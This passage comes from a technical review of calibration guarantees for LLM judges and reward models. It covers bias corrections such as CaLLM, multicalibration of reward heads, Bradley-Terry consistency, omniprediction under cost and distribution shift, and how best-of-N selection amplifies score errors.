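| PKU | 73,900 | 22.5% | 19.8% | 5.6% | 2.8% |
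| ArenaExpl | 53,800 | 16.2% | 11.5% | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| PPE | 10,200 | 16.1% | 12.1% | 7.5% | 4.0% |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | 13.1% | 12.2% | 5.2% | 4.7% |
| MTBench | 709 | 16.2% | 18.3% | 13.5% | 12.3% |

Without named groups, CaLLM lowered the raw judge's error by a median of about 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for family. The paper's five baselines are the raw judge and four existing remedies:

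- BPC queries the judge with the responses in both orders and averages the scores.
- PORTIA interleaves parts of the two responses in one prompt.
- CalibraEval learns from swapped orders how to adjust the scores.
- LenControl predicts what the judge would say if both responses had the same length.

The best of these reached medians of about 36%, 22% and 31%. CaLLM had the lowest error in 11 of 14 combinations of dataset and bias, and the exceptions were all on the two smallest datasets.

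This comparison puts the existing remedies at a disadvantage because they use human labels at most to choose their settings. LenControl also removes the effect of length even where people share the judge's preference. Temperature scaling is a fairer baseline because it learns from the same labels. It fits a single number that makes all scores more or less extreme, without using group membership. Based on the figures in the paper's appendix, it lowered the median error by 55% for position and 37% for family, but by only 12% for length.

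Much of what the paper counts as position and family bias therefore looks like general overconfidence. On ArenaExpl, the raw judge's error is 16.11% for position, for family, and for 1,000 automatically generated groups, which suggests that the largest error in each case was the error over the whole population. Groups made the clearest difference for length. Two other group methods, which used clusters of similar comparisons, still had length errors of about 17% on PKU, presumably because such clusters do not separate comparisons by which response is longer.

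CaLLM also raised accuracy by an average of 4.6 percentage points and lowered log loss by about 24%. On RewardBench, accuracy rose from 86% to 93%. Temperature scaling alone produced more than half of the drop in log loss on four of the five datasets. It should not change any verdict, but the appendix shows accuracy rising by one or two points with it, for no obvious reason. The rest of CaLLM's accuracy gain may come less from removing bias than from the embeddings, since trees that learn human preferences from embeddings are in effect a small reward model.

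The results were similar with a weaker judge, Qwen 2.5-7B, for which CaLLM had the lowest error in 10 of 12 combinations. A developer can also use CaLLM with a judge available only through an API by taking the embeddings from a separate model. With a small embedding model, CaLLM still beat the best existing remedy in 10 of 14 combinations, but the length error rose on every dataset.

### Significance tests and certified bounds

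The paper reports that CaLLM left no strong evidence of miscalibration in 12 of the 14 combinations. An error counts as strong evidence only if it exceeds 4.71σ (a p-value of 0.00001), where σ is the noise expected from a perfectly calibrated judge. The raw judge already passed this test in five combinations, all on the two smallest datasets.

Almost any judge passes when there are few labels. On MTBench, each round tested only about 142 comparisons, so σ is about 6% and a judge passes with any error up to roughly 28%. On PKU, the limit is about 3.4%. CaLLM therefore passed on MTBench with a length error of 13.5% but failed on ArenaExpl with a length error of 4.5%. Even a perfectly calibrated judge would show an error of about 10% on MTBench by chance, so that dataset is of little use for comparing the methods.

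PKU and ArenaExpl are large enough to set aside the fresh labels that a certificate covering these biases would need. Position, length and family define 59 groups, counting all their intersections, and ten confidence bands divide these into 590 cells. By the Hoeffding formula given earlier, about 8,100 labels are enough to estimate every cell's error, averaged over the whole population, to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. The developers would first have to choose one corrected judge, because their five rounds of testing produced five.

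Some claims in the text also do not match the tables:

- The text says that naming the groups always lowers the error. This holds in the main results, but with the Qwen judge the position error on MTBench rose slightly, from 11.8% to 12.0%. With the separate embedding model, the family error rose on two datasets.
- The text says that naming the groups brings every error below 4.71%. The tables show this for errors measured in σ. On MTBench, the percentages are still around 12%.
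- The text puts CaLLM's family error within one standard error of the best method on RewardBench and MTBench. The gaps are 0.5 and 1.4 points, larger than the standard error of either method being compared.

PKU raises a more serious question, because the paper gives three different reasons for reporting no family error there: the dataset does not identify the models, no response comes from the judge's family, and the same model wrote both responses in each pair. If the first or third is true, the alphabetical order of model names cannot determine which response is A. An arbitrary order would make the two position groups random halves of the data, which would explain why the features predicted membership in them no better than chance.

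The paper interprets the fall in PKU's position error from 12.3% to 2.8% as evidence that CaLLM can correct errors on a group that its features do not identify. If the groups are random halves, better overall calibration would have had the same effect.

### Calibrating a whole panel

The verdicts of other judges can also help predict a judge's errors. In CaLLM's bound, each additional verdict is a feature that can lower λ. *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, from May 2026, argues for keeping the whole panel of judges and calibrating its combined score, instead of keeping only the most accurate judges, as developers often do.

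Suppose one judge is right 80% of the time and another 60%, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the better judge is more likely to be right, so the weaker one never changes the verdict and accuracy stays at 80%. But the better judge is right about 86% of the time when they agree and 73% when they disagree. Using these probabilities instead of 0.8 lowers the Brier score from 0.160 to 0.156. The paper proves that if the true probabilities are known, adding a judge never worsens the best possible Brier score or log loss. A judge that is right 30% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, because one can reverse its verdicts.

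In practice, developers must estimate each judge's reliability from limited labels, so a larger panel could still do worse. The paper tested this on four benchmarks with panels of 38 to 174 judges. Before calibration, using only the best judges helped. On JudgeBench, the five best judges together were right on 79.3% of pairs, compared with 73.9% for the whole panel. After calibration, the whole panel had a lower log loss than the best three or five judges on every benchmark. On RewardBench 2, the whole panel's log loss was 0.006, compared with 0.013 for the best five.

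These log losses are implausibly low. On JudgeBench, calibration raised the accuracy of a simple majority vote from 70.4% to 100%, although it only adjusts one number per pair. Isotonic regression reached a log loss of 0.001 on all four benchmarks, the lowest value possible under the paper's limits on probabilities. Memorizing labels, the paper's explanation, would not help on held-out pairs. More likely, the data coded the correct response as 1 in every pair, and the calibration method learned to answer 1. If so, the experiments provide almost no evidence about the value of weak judges, though the theorem does not depend on these results.

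### Sharing a correction across models

CaLLM's training and test data had separate prompts, but responses from the same models could appear in both. The correction may therefore have partly learned which models people prefer, and it might not work for a new model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, May 2026) showed how badly a correction can fail when evaluators carry it over from one model to another.

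The judges in this study graded single answers as correct or incorrect, and the goal was to estimate each model's accuracy. A standard correction uses labeled answers to measure the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity, the share of wrong answers it rejects. If the judge accepts a share a of all answers, the corrected accuracy is

(a + specificity − 1) / J, where J = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

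J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Using the same sensitivity and specificity for every model saves labels, but assumes the judge makes the same kinds of errors on all of them.

Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. The shared correction used labels only for Qwen's answers. With Mistral Large as the judge, the approximate figures were as follows.

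| | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% |
| Sensitivity | 74.6% | 98.8% |
| Specificity | 34.8% | 39.5% |
| Answers the judge accepted | 69.9% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy after the shared correction | 24% | 57% |

Gemma was better by 4.8 points, but the raw verdicts favored Qwen by 12.7 points. The shared correction increased Qwen's lead to 33 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 49. Applying the same correction to both models divides the raw difference by Qwen's J of 0.38, which makes Qwen's incorrect lead almost three times as large.

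The cause is the correction's error on one group, the answers that Gemma wrote and the judge rejected. The figures in the table imply that about 7% of Qwen's rejected answers were correct, compared with about 70% of Gemma's. A correction learned from Qwen therefore underestimates the share of Gemma's rejected answers that were correct by more than 60 percentage points. One possible reason for the difference between the models is that the judge saw each model's reasoning without the final answer, and had to reject reasoning that did not fully support the correct answer. The judge would then reject more correct answers from a model that often reached them through incomplete reasoning.

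Collecting labels for each model separately amounts to specifying this group. One such method, PPI++, starts from the accuracy on a model's own labeled answers and uses the judge's verdicts only to the extent that they are informative. It correctly ranked Gemma ahead, but estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7.

Fiedler recommends comparing J between models before sharing a correction, and treats a clear difference as a warning. But sharing can be unsafe even without a clear difference. On mathematics questions, the confidence interval for the difference in J included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction put Qwen ahead by 8.9 points, with an interval of 3.0 to 15.6.

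To justify sharing error rates between two models, an auditor has to bound how much the judge's error rates differ between them. If specificity is the same for both, the error in a model's corrected accuracy is its true accuracy times the difference in sensitivity, divided by J. In the biology comparison, this error is twice the difference in sensitivity. To be sure of ranking the two models correctly, the auditor would have needed to show that the judge's sensitivity differed between them by less than about 2.4 points, but it actually differed by 24.

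## Applying the guarantees to reward models

A judge that compares two responses can state a probability, which an auditor can check directly against people's choices. A reward model gives each response a score that means little by itself, so the guarantees apply only after a formula has turned these scores into probabilities. The formula limits which errors an audit can find and how a developer can correct them.

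### What comparisons reveal about a reward

A Bradley-Terry probability depends only on the difference between two rewards, so any part of the reward that depends on the prompt alone cancels out. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, therefore describes a reward model as a proxy trained from comparisons rather than an absolute measurement device.

An auditor who has comparisons can test the pair probabilities. Researchers have done this for whole populations for years. *SuperHF* (2023), for example, sorted test pairs by score difference and compared the accuracy in each bin with the logistic curve.

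The same auditor cannot test the absolute level of a reward. It could certify the pair probabilities perfectly and still miss the large gaps in acceptance between languages described earlier, because both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt and any shift in reward common to both cancels out. To certify a threshold, an auditor needs labels for single responses and a fitted curve that converts rewards into probabilities of acceptance.

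Process reward models, which score partial solutions to reasoning problems, are an exception. One can read their normalized scores as the probability that the solution will end in a correct answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) reports that leading models often overestimate this probability.

A reward model scores each response separately, so it cannot favor a response for coming first. If it gives the first response a 0.7 probability of being preferred, reversing the pair changes that probability to 0.3. This symmetry makes some group checks uninformative. If the order of the responses is random, the average residual on Hindi prompts is zero for every reward model, however bad, because reversing a pair changes the sign of its residual. The auditor has to use groups that depend on how the two responses differ, such as "the prompt is in Hindi and the first response is longer", or check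 residuals within confidence bands.

### What training already guarantees

Developers often build a reward model by adding one linear layer, the reward head, to a language model. The language model turns a prompt and response into a list of features, and the head computes the reward as a weighted sum of them with weights w. Let d be the features of the first response minus those of the second. The predicted probability is then

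f(X) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·d)).

Training minimizes the log loss, −Y ln f(X) − (1 − Y) ln(1 − f(X)). If w·d rises slightly, the loss changes at the rate f(X) − Y, and w·d itself changes by d_j for each unit of the weight w_j. The derivative of the loss with respect to w_j is therefore −(Y − f(X))d_j. At the minimum, this derivative averages zero for every weight, so

E[(Y − f(X)) d_j] = 0 for every feature j.

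This is multiaccuracy with feature differences in place of groups. It holds on the training distribution and extends to every weighted sum of the feature differences.

Suppose one feature records whether a response contains code. Its difference is 1 if only the first response has code, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise. If the order is random, the condition makes the average residual zero both when the difference is 1 and when it is −1. If people choose the response with code in 62% of the comparisons where only one response has it, the reward model's average predicted probability for that response is also 0.62.

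The reward difference, w·d, is one of these weighted sums, so multiplying all rewards by a common factor cannot lower the log loss further. A fully trained head already includes the temperature scaling that removed much of the judge's error in the CaLLM experiments.

Because the last layer is still linear, the condition also holds when developers train the whole network, if training reaches a point where the gradient is zero. But it may be unclear what the learned features represent. The guarantee does not cover a preference for length specific to medical prompts unless some weighted sum of the features expresses it. The condition also does not guarantee calibration within confidence bands.

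### Regularization, early stopping and new data

Regularization adds a penalty for large weights, which moves the minimum of the training loss. If the penalty is λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, the average product of the residual and each feature difference can be as large as λ. Gopalan and colleagues prove that training with this kind of penalty still gives multiaccuracy, and that the largest entry of the log loss's gradient equals the multiaccuracy error. If the penalty is λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, that average is λw_j for feature j, so the error is largest on the features with the largest weights, and the model underestimates how much people care about those features.

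Developers often fine-tune a reward model for a single pass through the data, and stopping this early leaves the gradient nonzero. They can at least use the gradient to measure the remaining error on the training data, with almost no extra computation.

Low error on the training data may not carry over to new comparisons. A head with 4,096 features can fit 4,096 comparisons almost perfectly even if the labels are random, as long as no feature difference is a weighted sum of the others. The training residuals are then close to zero, but the predictions for new comparisons are useless. As with any other correction, certifying the result requires fresh labels.

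The guarantees would depend on the training distribution even with unlimited data. Suppose people choose the response with code in 70% of comparisons on programming prompts and 50% on others, and the two kinds of prompt are equally common. A head that has only the code feature predicts 60% for both. If programming prompts later make up 80% of traffic, the true average is 66%, so the prediction is six points too low. Training a language model on the rewards also changes which responses the reward model scores.

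### Why a patch can leave no reward that fits

Suppose a reward model compares a long answer a, a medium one b and a short one c to the same prompt. It assigns probability 0.6 to a beating b and 0.6 to b beating c. Each probability corresponds to odds of 1.5 to 1. In the Bradley-Terry model these odds multiply, so the odds of a beating c are 2.25 to 1, a probability of about 0.69.

An auditor now finds that the predictions are too high in the group "the first response is more than twice as long as the second", where people have no preference. Only the comparison of a with c is in this group, and a patch lowers its predicted probability to 0.5. No set of rewards fits the new probabilities, because a needs a higher reward than b, and b needs a higher reward than c, but a and c would need equal rewards.

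| Comparison | Before the patch | After the patch | Best single reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| b over c | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| a over c | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

The last column shows the reward with the lowest log loss if people's choices follow the patched probabilities and all three comparisons are equally common. Each of its predictions is off by about 0.07. This reward still has the multiaccuracy that log-loss training guarantees, since it predicts the right total number of wins for each response. No single reward brings all three errors below 0.06. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' result that a multicalibrated predictor always exists therefore does not carry over to predictors that must come from a single reward.

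Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives the general rule that some reward fits a set of pair probabilities if and only if their log-odds add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons. That reward is unique up to a constant. Around the cycle from a to b to c and back to a, the patched log-odds add up to 0.41 + 0.41 + 0 = 0.81 (the terms are rounded), so no reward fits the patched probabilities.

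When no reward function fits the preferences exactly, the best-fitting one can reverse a majority preference. In one of Xing's examples, people choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 88%. A wins both its comparisons, but B's large win over C raises B's fitted reward above A's. The fitted model therefore predicts that people choose A over B about 47% of the time.

Ordinary recalibration can cause the same problem. Temperature scaling doesn't, because it multiplies all log-odds by the same number, so a reward still fits the recalibrated probabilities. But isotonic regression might lower 0.69 to 0.60 and leave 0.60 unchanged, and then no reward fits them.

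### Do people's choices fit a single reward?

Xing tested this on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare responses from two anonymous language models. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs left about 15,000 votes on 32 models. The best-fitting scores, one per model, failed to account for 4.2% of the total squared size of the log-odds, compared with 2.5% expected from noise (p = 0.008).

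The misfit is real but small. After a rough correction for noise, the best single score loses about 0.0013 bits per comparison, which corresponds to an error of around two percentage points in a typical win rate. The evidence for the misfit weakened to p = 0.06 when ties counted as half a win. Each score is also an average over many prompts for a whole model, so the misfit could be larger for individual responses.

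*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives two reasons why choices may not fit a single reward. People may judge different pairs by different qualities, and annotators may disagree with one another. Disagreement alone can produce the patched probabilities above. Suppose 50% of people rank the answers a, b, c, 30% rank them c, b, a, 10% rank them b, c, a, and 10% rank them c, a, b. Each person is consistent, but 60% prefer a to b, 60% prefer b to c, and 50% prefer a to c.

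Other mixtures of rankings give the same percentages. In this mixture, b is the favorite of 10% of people, but in another it is the favorite of 30%. An auditor therefore cannot learn from comparisons of two responses, even with unlimited labels, how many people would choose b from all three. To find out, the auditor has to ask people to rank three or more responses.

Many preference datasets record only the majority's choice, which hides disagreement. If 60% of people prefer a response, a majority of three randomly chosen annotators will prefer it about 65% of the time, and a majority of a very large panel almost always will. A reward model calibrated to majority votes will therefore look overconfident about individuals' choices. A certificate should state whether its labels are majority votes or individual choices.

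### Correcting the reward itself

A developer can correct the reward, replace it with pair scores, or use several rewards. As of late 2026, no published study appears to have multicalibrated a reward model directly and measured its group errors against human labels, so the evidence for each option is indirect.

Adding a number to a response's reward gives another valid reward function, provided that the number depends only on the prompt and that response. Developers can choose these additions by minimizing log loss on labeled comparisons, which gives multiaccuracy for the properties they include. They cannot in general obtain multicalibration this way, because it requires corrections within each confidence band, and the band depends on both responses in a comparison.

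Length corrections have this form. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) estimate the average reward at each response length and subtract it. This raised the RewardBench scores of 33 reward models by an average of 3.11 points, without any human labels. But the method assumes that true quality does not depend on length, so, like LenControl, it also removes any preference for length that people share. Fitting the length adjustment to people's choices instead would make it a multiaccuracy correction.

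*CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to patching a group. Zhu and colleagues found that reward models overrate some language models' responses, compared with those models' ratings on Chatbot Arena. The ratings imply how often one model should beat another. They add a constant to all rewards for an overrated model's responses, chosen so that the model's average predicted win rate matches the rate implied by the ratings. They then relabel the training pairs with the shifted rewards and fine-tune the reward model on them. On RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, this raised the average accuracy of each of five reward models by 0 to 1.5 points more than the same fine-tuning without the constant.

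A further experiment used a separately fitted constant for each of six categories of prompt. The mismatch between predicted and expected win rates ranged from 0.32 for mathematics to 0.89 for factual questions. Average accuracy was 72.3%, compared with 71.4% for a single constant and 69.9% for the original model.

This method is the closest to group-wise patching of a reward model, but its target is doubtful. It defines only an overall expected win rate. Applying that rate to every category would impose the same win rate on a model in mathematics and creative writing, even if the model is much better at one of them.

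The corrections also affected other groups. With the original rewards, emojis appeared 2.4 times as often in the preferred responses of the training pairs as in the rejected ones, but with the single constant, they appeared only 0.6 times as often. The constant penalizes everything the overrated model tends to do, and without human labels for responses with emojis, we can't tell whether it overcorrected for them.

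Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) show in *InfAlign* that the spread of rewards can vary by prompt. They scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts with a reward model trained on helpfulness comparisons, and plotted the scores against their ranks. For most prompts, the points lay far from the straight line that the paper defines as perfect calibration, and the size of the deviation differed between prompts.

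*InfAlign* uses "calibrated" in a different sense. Its calibrated reward is the share of a reference model's responses that a given response beats according to the reward model itself, so it uses no human labels. In its measurements, the same difference in reward can correspond to a large difference in rank on one prompt and a small one on another. The rewards may still be correct, because the quality of responses may vary more on one prompt than on the other.

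Balashankar and colleagues replace each reward with this share, which improved training in several of their experiments. The replacement preserves the order of the responses to a prompt but gives the rewards the same spread for every prompt, even if people would find all the responses to a prompt about equally good. The new rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the Bradley-Terry formula could never give a probability above 0.73 if it used them directly. A developer who wants calibrated pair probabilities would have to rescale the rewards, and one scaling factor for all prompts might not be enough.

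### Accepting pair scores

If a developer gives up the single reward, the standard algorithms can correct the pair probabilities without new theory. Nothing in *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* requires the initial score to come from a judge, so the developer could apply its method to a reward model's probabilities. Each patch would have to correct both orders of a pair together so that their probabilities still add up to 1.

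The disadvantage of pair scores is that many uses of a reward model need one number per response. Choosing the best of 16 responses can take 120 comparisons, and there may be no response that beats all the others. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes the General Preference Model, which reduces the computation by giving each response a list of numbers and computing each pair score from two lists. The model can represent cycles of preference, and reversing a pair only changes the sign of its score.

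A developer could also train on the original reward and use the corrected probabilities only to compare responses. A certificate for those probabilities would not apply to the reward used in training.

### Using several rewards

In the example with four rankings, four reward functions weighted by 50%, 30%, 10% and 10% reproduce all the vote shares exactly. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea. Each reward function in a collection counts as a weighted vote for the response it scores higher, and a response's share of the vote is the predicted probability that a person prefers it. The collection is pairwise calibrated within ε if the average squared difference between this share and the share of people who prefer the response is at most ε.

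This requirement is much stronger than ordinary calibration because it applies to each pair separately. It limits the multicalibration error, averaged over the whole population, to √ε on every possible group, including groups nobody has listed. If ε = 0.01, no group's error can exceed 0.1.

Halpern and colleagues prove that a number of rewards proportional to 1/ε is enough. Finding a perfectly calibrated collection is NP-hard even for a single prompt with known vote shares, so they use a heuristic similar to boosting. They train one reward model on the vote shares, train the next on the remaining errors, and adjust the weights.

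The method was tested on four datasets with several ratings per pair, using reward models built from Llama 3 8B. On all four, two to four rewards together matched the vote shares on new prompts better than any single deterministic reward could. A deterministic reward here predicts a share of either 0 or 1 for each pair, so its squared error on a pair is at least (1 − m)², where m is the majority's share of the votes.

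That is a weak baseline, because predicting 1/2 for every pair gives an error of (m − 1/2)², which is lower than the best deterministic reward's (1 − m)² by 0.75 − m. The constant prediction therefore beats the best deterministic reward whenever the average majority share is below 75%. The average was 63% in MultiPref and 74% in HelpSteer2, two of the four datasets. Two equally weighted rewards that always disagreed would have passed the test on both, since together they predict 1/2 for every pair.

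The result is more impressive on Reddit summaries, where the average majority share was 84% and a constant prediction would do much worse than the baseline. A comparison with the Bradley-Terry probabilities of one well-trained reward model would be a better test of whether several rewards are worth using.

Measuring pairwise calibration also requires more than one vote per pair. With four annotators and a true share of 63%, the observed share has a variance of about 0.058, so even a perfectly calibrated collection would appear to have an error of that size. An auditor can estimate this noise from the disagreement between annotators and subtract it.

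A developer who knows the relevant groups of people may not need a reward model. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) use one comparison per person to learn directly which responses to show members of overlapping groups. They guarantee that the members of each group would not, on average, substantially prefer any fixed mix of responses to what they receive. The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups.

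In a test on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, the best fixed mix gave the worst-served group 1.08 times the satisfaction that the learned choices did, compared with 1.28 times for a standard method that ignores groups. However, the method chooses among a fixed set of candidates for one prompt, so unlike a reward model, it cannot score a new response.

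## Using a certified score for decisions and training

Developers use evaluators' scores to filter responses, choose among drafts and train language models. A certificate bounds average errors on one distribution of cases, so it is most useful when the cases stay the same and only the decision changes. The guarantee is much weaker when a system picks responses because they score well.

### One score for many filters

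Suppose that accepting a bad response costs a and rejecting a good one costs b. If a response is good with probability p, accepting it costs (1 − p)a on average and rejecting it costs pb. Accepting is therefore cheaper when

p > a / (a + b).

If showing a bad response is as harmful as withholding a good one, the threshold is 0.5. If it is four times as harmful, the threshold is 0.8, and if it is nineteen times as harmful, the threshold is 0.95. A developer who knew the true probabilities could use one score for all three kinds of customer.

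In *Omnipredictors*, Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021) asked when imperfect predictions can serve a whole family of cost functions. A predictor is an omnipredictor if, for each cost function in the family, a simple adjustment of its predictions does nearly as well as the best rule in a given class. For a filter, the adjustment is the choice of threshold, which requires no new labels. The usual alternative is to train a separate model for each cost function, because the best rule can differ between them.

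The paper proves that multicalibration is enough if the cost function is convex and does not change too steeply. If each score equals the observed acceptance rate at that score and the multicalibration error is α, then a filter's average cost exceeds that of the best rule in the class by at most 2αB, where B is the larger of a and b. With α = 0.01, a = 7 and b = 3, the excess is at most 0.14 per response.

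Multicalibration means that about 80% of the responses scored 0.8 are good in every group that is common enough at that score. A rule that accepts only the medical responses scored 0.8 therefore gets about the same mix of good and bad responses as a rule that accepts only the others. Neither rule can do much better than treating all these responses alike, and the threshold accepts or rejects them all, depending on which has the lower expected loss.

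The guarantee applies only to losses that add up over responses, so it does not cover a target such as "no more than three harmful responses a day". It can fail for non-convex losses and against rules that put a threshold on a numerical feature. For example, if the family contains answer length only as a number, a rule that accepts answers of over 300 words may beat the evaluator. The auditor would have to add "over 300 words" to the family as a group.

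### Good decisions overall, bad ones in a group

Calibrated multiaccuracy is enough for many filters. In their 2022 paper on loss minimization, Gopalan and colleagues prove this for any bounded loss function when the competing rules are yes-or-no groups. The proof starts with labels simulated from the evaluator's probabilities, for which the evaluator's thresholds are the best possible. Switching to the real labels can change this only by changing the loss of the evaluator's own decisions, which calibration keeps small, or the loss of a competing rule, which multiaccuracy keeps small.

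The judge described earlier, whose medical scores are backward, satisfies calibrated multiaccuracy with zero error. If accepting a bad response has a loss of 7 and rejecting a good one has a loss of 3, the threshold is 0.7, so a filter accepts the responses scored 0.8 and rejects those scored 0.6.

| Cases | Average cost with the judge's scores | Accepting or rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 1.6 | 2.1 |
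| Medical prompts | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Other prompts | 0.6 | 2.1 |

As the theorem guarantees, no group in the family gives a rule with lower loss for all prompts, but on medical prompts, ignoring the judge would give a lower loss. With multicalibrated scores equal to the true rate in each cell, the same threshold would give a loss of 1.1 overall and 1.6 on medical prompts.

*Omnipredictors* extends its guarantee to each group separately, but this requires the family to include the intersection of the group with every competing rule. Small groups also need a smaller tolerance. For one of 23 equally common languages, the tolerance has to be 46 times smaller to give the same bound on the extra loss.

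Calibrated multiaccuracy also lets users forecast the loss from a threshold without labels. For the judge above, the scores imply a loss of 0.2 × 7 = 1.4 for each accepted response and 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 for each rejected one. The average is 1.6, which is also the true loss over all prompts. On medical prompts the forecast would again be 1.6, but the true loss is 2.6.

Casacuberta and colleagues prove in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* that reliable forecasts of this kind require a form of calibrated multiaccuracy. Their argument uses an action whose expected loss is the same for either label. For example, if accepting a bad response has a loss of 7 and rejecting a good one has a loss of 3, accepting with probability 0.3 has an expected loss of 2.1 in both cases, so the forecast for this action is always right. Suppose the forecast of the difference in loss between the evaluator and any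 competing rule is right within α. Comparing the evaluator with this action shows that the forecast of the evaluator's own loss is also right within α. The forecast for each competing rule is then right within 2α.

Good decisions do not require accurate probabilities. Suppose half of all responses are good, no group in the family helps to tell which, and an evaluator scores every response 0.5. Raising the score of every good response to 1 cannot make decisions worse, but it brings the average score to 0.75 when only half of the responses are good. A user who only wants good decisions may therefore need fewer labels. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) proves lower bounds on the difficulty of reaching omniprediction through calibrated multiaccuracy. Casacuberta and colleagues caution that such comparisons depend on measuring calibration by ECE.

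Ordinary isotonic regression is a less demanding option. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) shows that the recalibrated score is an omnipredictor, but only relative to other adjustments that never reverse the order of the scores. Isotonic regression therefore suits a developer who wants one recalibrated score for many thresholds and does not need guarantees for groups.

### When the cases change

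A customer's traffic may differ from the cases in the audit. Let w(x) be the density ratio, meaning how many times as common case x is in the new traffic as in the old. Let p(x) be the true probability that its label is 1, and assume that p(x) stays the same. The average residual in the new traffic is

E_new[Y − f(X)] = Σ P_new(x)(p(x) − f(x)) = Σ P_old(x)w(x)(p(x) − f(x)) = E_old[w(X)(Y − f(X))].

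This is the multiaccuracy formula with w in place of the group g. If w belongs to the certified class, the old certificate bounds the new error. If w is W times a function in the class, the bound is W times the tolerance.

The formula explains the six-point error in the previous section's example. There, a reward head predicted 60% for responses with code, but the true rate was 70% on programming prompts and 50% on others. When programming prompts grow from 50% to 80% of traffic, w is 1.6 for them and 0.4 for the rest, so the new average residual is 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.06. If the auditor had included "programming prompt" in the family, they would have found the error in the old data.

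When the mix of languages changes, w is a weighted sum of the language groups. With 23 equally common languages and a tolerance of 0.002 for each, the average error stays below 0.046 for any new mix, even if all the traffic is in Greek.

Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022) developed this use of the guarantees in *Universal adaptability*. Their example is a hospital whose findings other hospitals want to apply to their own patients. The standard method, propensity score reweighting, estimates w separately for each new population and uses it to reweight the old labeled data. Kim, Kern and colleagues instead train one predictor on the old data and average its predictions over the new patients. They call a predictor universally adaptable if, for any new population, this average is almost as accurate as the best reweighting from a given class. They prove that a predictor has this property if it is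 multiaccurate on the corresponding density ratios.

The developer of an evaluator could therefore certify its score once and let each customer estimate its own acceptance rate from unlabeled responses. The class may have to contain more than groups, because logistic regression, the most common way to estimate propensity scores, produces ratios that change gradually. If w is outside the class, the bound grows by the average distance between w and the nearest function that the certificate covers. *Multi-CATE* (2024) describes universal adaptability as a small bias under any unknown shift within a broad class. *Multicalibration Boosting* also includes a theorem on when multicalibration, and not just the average, carries over.

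A customer can check part of this without labels by training a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. If the classifier relies on a feature outside the certified family, the certificate may not apply. But no check on unlabeled data can establish that p(x) stayed the same. For example, if the customer's users are nurses and the annotators were students, the same answer may have a different chance of acceptance. The formula also doesn't cover responses that never occurred in the old data.

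### Choosing the best of several responses

Best-of-N sampling changes the distribution of responses even if the prompts and the language model stay the same. Suppose an evaluator gives 1% of responses its top score of 0.95, but only 45% of those are good. It gives all other responses 0.7, and 70% of those are good. The top score is too high by 0.5, but the average error over the population is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, which is within a tolerance of 0.01.

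If each response to every prompt independently has a 1% chance of getting the top score, the probability that at least one of N responses gets it is 1 − 0.99^N. When at least one does, the system selects a response with that score.

| N | Selected responses with the top score | Average score | Share actually good | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
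| 16 | 15% | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| 256 | 92% | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

As N grows, the selected responses' scores rise while their quality falls. For N = 16, the top-scored responses are about 15 times as common among the selected responses as among all responses. Choosing the best of N can make a response at most N times as common, so the error from any one cell can grow by a factor of at most N. To keep that error below 0.05 for N = 16, the auditor needs a tolerance of about 0.003 for the cell.

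Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give the general formula. Let u be a response's rank among possible responses to the same prompt, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the average true quality at that rank. The expected quality of the selected response is

V(N) = ∫ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

The weight N u^(N−1) is the density ratio. At N = 64, about half of the weight falls on the top 1% of ranks. If two evaluators have the same Q(u) except in the top fraction δ of ranks, and quality lies between 0 and 1, their results differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N. With δ = 0.01 and N = 16, this bound is the 15% in the table.

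Temperature scaling cannot help, because the formula depends only on the order of the scores, which temperature scaling preserves. A patch that lowers the bad responses' scores from 0.95 to 0.45 does help, because it ranks them below the others. An auditor can find this error by having annotators label only top-scored responses, or only the winners of best-of-16 contests. About 400 labels are enough to estimate the average error of either set to within 0.05.

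In general, how far quality falls depends on the errors. Gui and colleagues analyze scores equal to true quality plus independent noise. With Gaussian noise, increasing N keeps improving the expected quality of the selected response. With heavy-tailed noise, where extreme errors are more common, the highest scores eventually reflect almost only noise as N grows, and expected quality falls back to that of a random choice. If the noise is larger for bad responses, even Gaussian noise can make best-of-N worse than choosing at random. A group of poor responses with very variable scores can therefore supply most of the selected responses, even if the group's average residual is zero.

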